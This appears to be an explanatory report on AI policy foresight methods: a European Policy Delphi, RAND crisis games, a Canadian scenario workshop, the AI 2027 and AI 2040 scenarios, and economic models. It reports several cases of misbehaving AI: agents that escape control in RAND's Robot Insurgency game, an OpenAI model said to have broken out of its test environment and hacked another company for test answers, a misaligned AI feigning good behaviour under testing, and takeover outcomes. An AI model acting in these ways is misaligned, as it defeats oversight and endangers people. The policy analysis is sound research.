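In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds, usually with the aim of bringing them closer to agreement. A Policy Delphi is instead meant to bring out disagreements about what to do. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report on a Policy Delphi about European AI policy that they ran between April and June 2024. Of the 203 people they invited, 29 took part; 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Participants rated statements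 from 1 to 5 for probability and desirability. The table gives the average scores.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
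| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the most desirable policies seemed among the least probable. The scores support this only in part. Restricting larger models was rated the least probable of the six policies, but also the least desirable. Global governance scored 2.91 for probability, which is almost neutral, and 28 percent of participants thought it likely. Far more, 81 percent, thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up.

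This kind of result can correct a list of robust policies, because a policy that works in every scenario is of little use if nobody will adopt it. The think tank's seven scorers did rate political feasibility, but they all worked for the organisation making the recommendations.

Only three of the panel's 29 participants came from industry, and this bias may help explain why 80 percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice. The study was closer to two linked surveys than to a usual Delphi, since participants did not see the full first-round results and some joined only for the second round.

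In the second round, participants rated the importance of measures for keeping AI regulation up to date. Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities came first, at 4.44 out of 5. A technology-neutral definition of AI scored 3.61, and supervised trials of new systems scored 3.39. The top rating fits the think tank's case for hiring experts and the appliedAI Institute's view that building institutional capacity is worthwhile however fast AI progresses. Because these findings come from such different methods, their agreement is better evidence than 100 favourable verdicts from one team.

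The panel gives the think tank less support on other points. Several of the twenty policies rely on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide. Participants were neutral on whether it would work for AI, with a score of 3.16. But they answered more than a year before OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those signatures suggest that European rules still have some influence on American companies. In the second round, participants were most divided over new scientific bodies such as a CERN for AI.

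The sharpest disagreement concerns the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations sees it as a way to remove overlapping duties without losing real protections. Ojanen and colleagues warn that it could take away tools that authorities need to enforce the AI Act. Both could be right about different parts of the package, so a useful stress test would have to assess each article separately.

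## Crisis games at RAND and in Ottawa

In a crisis game, people play officials in an invented emergency and have to respond with the laws, staff and equipment their government already has. The European think tank instead had its own staff judge how each policy would perform.

RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on exercises for the US Air Force in which teams had to respond to the use of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. RAND later applied the method to attacks on computer networks. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran an imaginary conflict between Iran and the United States six times in the first half of 1995, refining it each time.

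RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence now uses the method for AI, in a series called Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to handle mainly by passing laws in advance, and that policy will more likely develop through crises, which the government can at least prepare for.

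### How a game works

A game lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. In many games, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the American president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned departments but don't have to imitate any real official.

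In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis they only partly understand, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first decisions in hindsight. Some groups also use backcasting to ask what the government could have done to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

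The games are set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology and politics have barely changed unless the scenario includes a change, so most of the gaps they find already exist in government today. Notetakers record the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or playbooks, players thought someone should have written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several groups.

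### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Four groups played this scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The targets include self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

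All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the possible answers required incompatible responses. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, players needed China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

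Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down. They also had no detailed list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

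By the second turn, set a week later, the government knows that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

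Every group also wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, including China's. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks it would need to do so. Two groups were split over what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy suspect machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

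Smith and colleagues draw seven capabilities and five playbooks from these discussions. Players gave priority to three government preparations: the ability to quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin, possibly with help from AI companies; secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure; and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Other requests included rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent and a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

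### The rest of the series

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven in the centre's newsletter. The games took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per game if each lasted two hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The table shows the main sets of games that RAND has reported on.

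| Subject | Games | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Two Moonshots: a race to AGI | 6 | Reported in October 2025 |
| Viral Uplift: a pandemic from an AI-generated virus | 10 | Reported in April 2026 |
| Loss of control and related crises | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic crisis, business and civil society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
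| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |

Some games may appear in more than one report, so adding these numbers up could count them more than once. RAND says the loss-of-control report covers five scenarios, including "Business and Civil Society" and "European Energy". The economic report also uses "Business and Civil Society" games, from an overlapping period. The 17 games that RAND ran in Europe or with European scenarios may include some of the "European Energy" games.

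In RAND's Two Moonshots game, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. A group's advice may therefore depend heavily on whom RAND invites. Players agreed, however, that the government had to be able to check technical claims, since both the Chinese timetable and the company's request depended on them.

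The Viral Uplift scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether restricting AI models would be more useful than focusing on the people likely to misuse them.

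In the societal warfare games, China spreads propaganda that exploits American anger about job losses and unsafe AI, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes players struggling to distinguish protest from foreign influence in time to respond. The players also found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends naming in advance who leads the response when a campaign crosses state borders.

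### Emergency money approved in advance

The economic games come closest to proposing a threshold. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on games whose players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that if companies produced more with fewer employees, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Slowing the adoption of AI might protect jobs, but players feared that the United States would then lose ground to China, and they found no easy solution.

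RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and preparing emergency fiscal tools that activate when job displacement crosses a threshold. Legislators would approve the tools in advance, as with the labour ministry's retraining centre, so they wouldn't have to start negotiating during the crisis.

RAND's summary of the findings gives no value for the threshold and does not specify whether officials should count layoffs, benefit claims or something else. Without a measure and a value, legislators would still have to argue about whether the emergency had begun, even if they had given approval in advance. Players in a two-hour game are poorly placed to choose the value, which depends on data such as how many claims the unemployment system can process.

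### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed written scenarios in groups, without the roles and turns of a RAND game. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* in 2026.

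The scenarios combine three critical uncertainties. AI progress until 2030 can take five courses, from a stall to exponential growth. People may or may not be able to control the resulting systems reliably. There can be one, two or many leading developers. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations, favouring extreme ones because they considered them more challenging and more neglected. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability.

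| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse in cyberattacks and bioterrorism |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Critical systems fail, or people gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more ASIs under human control | War between the powers that control them |
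| Hyperpower | One ASI under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody controls | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. They still included the Hypercompetition and Hyperpower scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for such control. They left out a world that stays at AGI because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost immediately. A government that doubts this will not find a scenario in their set for a long period of roughly human-level AI.

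The organisers also chose only controllable versions of the weaker systems. Precarious Precipice mentions that agents might escape control, but none of its scenarios is built around an escape. RAND's players, by contrast, faced one in a game set only months in the future.

Precarious Precipice is also dated in one respect. By 2030, its agents complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but METR's time horizon had already reached 12 hours by February 2026.

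In the AI Stall discussion, participants concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without further technical progress. In the Precarious Precipice discussion, they worried that people would forget how to do work that AI had taken over. For a Hyperpower scenario in which the United States has the only superintelligence, they saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the American lead grew too large. When China had the only superintelligence, they identified no benefits, and some thought it would mean the end of the world. Several referred to the United States as Canada's ally, and a group from another country might have judged the two versions differently.

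Participants discussing the Rogue ASI scenario, like RAND's players, considered electromagnetic pulse attacks. They acknowledged that the attacks would cause mass starvation and destroy communications. Most of all, they wanted international agreements to prevent anyone from building such an ASI.

### The call to act immediately

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list 11 "no regrets" measures, such as monitoring AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They count a measure as "no regrets" if it would probably help in several scenarios, which is looser than the usual definition. They also list "necessary bets", which matter most in one particular scenario. One is an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence.

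Governments would normally prepare such bets and carry them out only if needed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to carry out both kinds of measure as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the stakes are extremely high. They also argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

The 5 percent argument is a convincing reason to have plans, but not to carry out all of them. The list for AI Stall includes promoting rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while the list for Precarious Precipice includes joint international limits on the overall level of adoption, if needed. A government can draft both policies today but can't sensibly pursue both at full strength, so it needs a threshold for switching from one to the other.

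Workshop participants called for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete metrics and prepared responses for when AI crosses certain thresholds. One asked which objective measures and milestones this would require. The published report gives no threshold values, but it suggests that scientists define capability levels above which developers would need authorisation. It also mentions the share of tasks that AI has automated as a possible basis for limits on adoption.

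The Canadian government has not clearly taken up the call. Its new AI strategy, published in June 2026, does not address security or military matters, as Policy Forum Politique's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* points out. In the same collection, a commentator cites the workshop report and argues that Canada should plan for AGI precisely because it will not build it (Policy Forum Politique, 2026). More than thirty members of the Canadian parliament have called superintelligence a national security priority.

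### Strengths and limits of games

Games are useful for finding where nobody has the authority to act and where coordination is slow. An official reading a plan to "shut down affected systems" may not ask who would do it, but a player who has to give the order will ask which systems, under what law and through which company. Outside the game, lawyers can then check whether any agency may order a robot manufacturer to disable its products, and officials can check whether the government knows where those robots are.

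Players' claims about how other people would behave are much weaker evidence. Players in the societal warfare games concluded that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. That may be true, but the players were former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, so the games measured what they believed about the public. Similarly, everyone in the Robot Insurgency games played on the American side, so their hope that a back channel would bring Chinese cooperation is an opinion about how China would act.

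The players are also a small, selected group. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had nine junior analysts and no current or former principals. RAND found many of its government players through their work on AI, their interest in it or recommendations from other invitees. A treasury secretary in a real crisis might know much less about AI than these players and be slower to accept that an AI agent was responsible.

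The designers' choices influence what players request. Players in Robot Insurgency don't know who the attacker is, so unsurprisingly they wanted better ways to identify attackers. Players who face a pandemic will want biological surveillance. Neither result shows that the simulated crisis is likely, or that the next real one will resemble it. Players also don't have to pay for what they request. A finance ministry would want to know which of the seven capabilities the Robot Insurgency players would keep if they could afford only two.

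A request is more persuasive when it recurs in very different crises. Games about rogue agents, a Chinese AGI programme and mass unemployment all led RAND to emphasise the government's ability to assess advanced AI for itself. But these games are not independent, because one research centre designed them and analysed the notes. For the economic games, the centre used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and researchers then reviewed the results.

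A separate team has run the game Intelligence Rising 43 times over four years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These findings support the RAND players' wish for cooperation with China. But they come from the facilitators' experience, and a game's rules partly determine how dangerous a race becomes.

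A small change to the rules can change a game's outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first version, and again after the designers gave one side more nuclear weapons. The designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The designers ran each version only a few times, and people might have behaved differently. The article also argues that most wargames presented as scientific experiments have too few controls and don't test whether their results could be due to chance.

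RAND does not present the Day After games as experiments of that kind. Girven describes their aim as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, warn that its list of capabilities is incomplete, and say they changed the scenario slightly between runs. They want many more runs before judging which policies are best. Breakwater is a newer game about whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from it.

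Combining games with other methods can strengthen the evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review to study what companies and civil society could do about AI risks.

Another is to change one condition and play again. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future Robot Insurgency players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or infrastructure that is already better protected. If these players made much the same decisions as earlier groups, the added capability would look less valuable than players had assumed.

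RAND could study the displacement threshold similarly, by giving different groups the same economic crisis with different numbers of layoffs and recording when they would release the emergency money. That would show how much disruption the players would tolerate, but not when the unemployment system would fail.

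## AI 2027 and AI 2040: two scenarios with detailed timelines

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, writes one long story with dates and numbers, while most scenario researchers write several short ones. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how companies could build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Millions of people read it, including the American vice president, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the group thinks governments should do instead.

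### AI 2027 and its two endings

The authors extrapolated trends, built models to forecast when AI would reach milestones, and asked experts for comments. They also ran tabletop games in which players act as presidents, company heads and AI systems. Most games begin a few months before AI can do AI research on its own and cover about a year.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. Each system helps build the next, and in 2027 AI takes over the research entirely. One system, Agent-4, makes research 50 times faster, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. A Chinese rival is two months behind.

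The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and humanity dies out. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) outlines the slowdown ending, in which the US government centralises computing power, outside researchers join the alignment work, and OpenBrain switches to designs whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the resulting superintelligence serves a committee of company leaders and officials, which gives a few people enormous power.

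The year in the title *AI 2027* is earlier than any of its authors' median forecasts for AGI at publication. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Kokotajlo saw roughly even odds of progress that fast when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

The main argument for so much detail is that it makes mistakes easier to identify. Readers can score a forecast that AI will reach 85 percent on a particular programming test by mid-2025, which they can't do with a warning that AI may progress rapidly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, later comparing it with events, and adjusting the forecast.

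### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The best score on the programming test was 74.5 percent, well short of the forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was 4 percent faster than in a central trajectory from the group's model, but a third slower than in the graph the group first published, which contained an error.

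The latest grading, published in August, is more favourable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Dividing the predicted wait for a milestone by this percentage gives the adjusted wait. A milestone predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months at 75 percent of the pace and arrive in August 2027. It would arrive in October 2027 at 70 percent and in March 2027 at 90 percent.

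This calculation assumes that the predicted events are only late, but some predictions were wrong. In the story, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which has not happened. Kokotajlo says alignment is also going somewhat worse than expected. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for the test's answers, which is more serious than anything in the story for that year. The authors also grade their own work, though they publish the individual predictions and results.

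Their newest forecasting method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The milestone is an automated coder, which is AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

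Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, the automated coder arrives 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured, the date is May 2029. METR thinks its measurements are too low, and Anthropic's staff may overrate the help they get from AI.

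The group's full model adds other factors, such as limits on computing power. Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 percent. Kokotajlo sees a 50 percent chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, so these forecasts estimate how long governments have if they do nothing.

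### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its new scenario, calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo explains that only the main policies are recommendations, and that nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them.

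The plan has four principles. Governments prevent AI from rapidly automating its own development. Companies publish almost all their AI research, while customers' conversations stay private. Many companies in many countries reach the same level, so nobody has a monopoly. Governments keep the ability to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses.

| Stage | What starts it | What ends it | Can anyone measure the end condition? |
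|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts | Both sides have located nearly all AI chips and can monitor their use | Mostly |
| Supervised development, 2030–35 | A consortium of most countries adopts the four principles | AI matches top human experts in every field | Partly, with tests |
| Pause at expert level, 2035–40 | AI reaches that level | Regulators are confident that they can align more capable AI | Not with present methods |
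| Gradual loosening, from 2040 | Regulators reach that confidence | People can no longer shut all AI down | Too late to matter |

The conditions become harder to measure as the stakes rise. In 2029 inspectors can count chips, but by 2035 regulators must judge whether AI equals the best people in every field. METR already struggles to measure the best models, even in software. In 2040 regulators must decide whether to trust AI systems with control that people may never recover. A misaligned system that knows it is being tested could behave well until it is given that control, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a system can be trusted.

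In the story, researchers solve this problem by 2037, partly with lie detectors that work on AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic critique, puts the chance of this happening in time at about 70 percent. If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo still thinks the plan is most likely to fail because national regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years.

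The 2029 pause has no threshold, because it begins when a president chooses to act. That is risky because preparing for it takes time. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months to build secure data centres that other countries can monitor. If an automated coder arrives in May 2028 and the data centres have to be ready by then, work has to start between November 2026 and November 2027 under the trigger formula from flood planning, so a deal in 2029 would come too late. On the same estimates, the trigger is an uplift of about 2.6 for the 18-month lead time and 9.3 for the 6-month one.

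Kokotajlo now says the story should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to about 10 percent. Because the limit is numerical, auditors could check it if companies opened their records.

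Plan A contains one clear trigger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that consumer devices need no special controls at present production levels. If production seemed on course to reach about twice that level, governments might have to limit it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or both.

### How the two countries would check each other

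Verification is practical mainly because a handful of factories make the advanced chips, and most of those chips go into enormous data centres. Hamamoto describes a search that begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Within a year, it covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 units. Inspectors visit the sites and check what they find against sales records and satellite images. Companies can keep running existing models, but each country fits the other's data centres with devices that reveal any new training.

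By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. That is about 2.8 million units, or a thousand times the amount a company must account for. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the untracked share at 1.5 percent in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He reports the group's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn that share into a decisive advantage, which gives the plan a deadline in addition to its conditions.

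AI 2040 proposes that countries keep building monitored data centres, partly to stay ahead of secret projects. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a secret project with 2.8 million would have less than 0.005 percent of that total. But if the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power for a race than they had before the deal. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the problem of dry tinder.

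AI 2040 proposes enforcing the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, China would destroy its machines in Canada to keep the United States from seizing them, and the United States would do the same in Mongolia. This punishes whoever breaks the deal without requiring an attack on the rival's territory. It works only if each government believes the other would destroy its own expensive equipment.

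The group estimates that the devices for checking existing data centres would cost less than $10 billion to develop and make, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The two countries could start without these devices by switching the chips off and sending inspectors to confirm that they were cold, but customers would be unable to use them.

### Scenario scrutiny

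The group wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. The writer repeatedly asks what happens next, and whether every government, company and person is doing what best serves their interests. If the plan works only because a rival ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer has found a weakness.

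Unlike a stress test, scenario scrutiny follows a single future that the policy helps to create. The method led the authors to revise Plan A while writing it. They wanted a pause before either country had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

The test also works on smaller proposals. In August 2026 the group suggested letting American companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If Congress passed this rule and a company finished an automated coder in January 2030, the coder could not work on AI research until October. In the group's default timeline, AI goes from an automated coder to superintelligence in three steps over about a year. Under the rule, the three steps would take at least 27 months if each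 one needs help from the system before it.

Companies update their models continually, so a company could respond by declaring a model finished in January and improving it until October. It could also rent its newest model to a friendly firm that does AI research. Regulators would therefore have to count the nine months from the last change to the model and check what affiliates and large customers use it for.

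China is harder to deal with. The group argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models. But by one measure, the best Chinese models were only about four months behind in August 2026. If they caught up, companies would press Congress to repeal the rule, and it might not last the 27 months. The rule could allow time for negotiations, but Congress would need a plan for a matching Chinese rule before the gap closed.

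The group acknowledges that passing such a test does not make a policy good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject bad bids but is not enough to win the contract. The equilibrium question can also mislead, because leaders sometimes act against their country's interests out of pride or anger.

### Objections to a single story

Any long chain of events is improbable, which is an obvious objection to Plan A, a 90-page scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who at first thought that too many improbable things had to go right but later took this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz adds that whatever happens will also include unlikely events.

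That is a good defence of the details but not of the conditions the plan depends on. The governments could choose another country if Canadian voters refused to host Chinese data centres, but the plan could not go ahead if China refused inspections. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

A plan can deserve support even if it is unlikely to happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, and 25 percent if companies race. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A from 5 to 10 percent, and the alternative was a race, it would reduce the risk of takeover by about 2.4 percentage points. These inputs are rough guesses, as Lifland says.

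The political assumptions are more troubling. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government follows its recommendations. The group's games cannot test that assumption, because the roughly ten games out of about 100 that tried Plan A began with the two countries already interested in a deal. Those games ended better on average, but that is little evidence of whether real governments would become interested in one.

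The games are more useful for showing which parts of the plan matter. In about two of them, players limited computing power without making research public. They made little progress on alignment, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

China may also not agree to Plan A. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie, but Plan A gives the United States 35 percent of computing power and robots, and China 20 percent. Some of the critics Mowshowitz answers think China might accept equality but never a permanent American lead. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them, and that few people in January 2020 expected lockdowns and trillions in cash payments. A crisis may well change what governments are willing to do, but Plan A also requires them to keep cooperating for 11 years,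 and by Alexander's account the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a vivid story can mislead, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. It recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that hold up across them. It describes four alternatives to Plan A, from racing ahead to a complete shutdown, but in much less detail, so readers can picture Plan A succeeding more easily than any of the alternatives.

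Detail can also make a scenario less convincing to readers. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis doubts that any realistic economy could grow by 50 percent in one year, as America's does in the story. Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast is optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

Another limitation is that every branch leads to superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make a huge effort to stop it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether AI will develop that fast and proposes a bargain between those who expect it and those who don't. Both groups would agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extraordinarily severe pandemic, and would become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these occurred. Both could accept this because each expects its own forecast to be correct.

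Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and honour it, since people have crossed many earlier red lines. The proposed triggers may also come too late. If AI can go from automated coding to superintelligence in a year, a government that waits for 25 percent unemployment may have no time left to negotiate. An uplift threshold would give earlier warning, but the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure it.

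### A tree of scenarios instead of a story

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, mapped four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. In one, countries build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In another, the United States runs a national project to gain control over AI worldwide. In the third, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do today, and in the fourth, countries are in a standoff and sabotage or threaten each other's projects.

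These branches cover much the same ground as the AI Futures Project's alternatives, but they lead to lists of research questions instead of a chronology. For a halt, researchers need to know how governments could locate AI chips and verify compliance with the agreement. A research funder can assign such questions without believing in any particular date, and no dramatic plot makes one branch seem more likely than the others. A minister will find the tree less useful because it does not follow a policy month by month to the point where a rival responds or an agency runs out of time.

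The tree also reflects the institute's preference for a halt. The institute considers the risks of the other three branches unacceptable. Its researchers later drafted the full text of an international agreement, and accepted that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

Nate Soares, the institute's president, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development instead. Kokotajlo would move towards supporting a shutdown if there were good reason to think an agreement could last for decades. Research on how long such agreements hold could therefore help governments choose between Plan A and a shutdown.

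## Economic scenarios and triggers for income support

Buterin proposes unemployment above 25 percent as one trigger for slowing AI down. Governments that want to support incomes before unemployment gets that high need to know how AI might affect wages and jobs. Economists disagree widely. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

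### Why wages could rise and then fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs for each. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has. The tasks complement each other, so a hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses.

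Output depends on capital K, the number of workers L, general productivity A and the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ:

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh set it to 0.5 in their simulations, which simplifies the equation to:

Y = A ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1−Φ)² ÷ L)

Workers earn more than machines do for the same work as long as labour is scarce, which is the case if:

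K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1−Φ)

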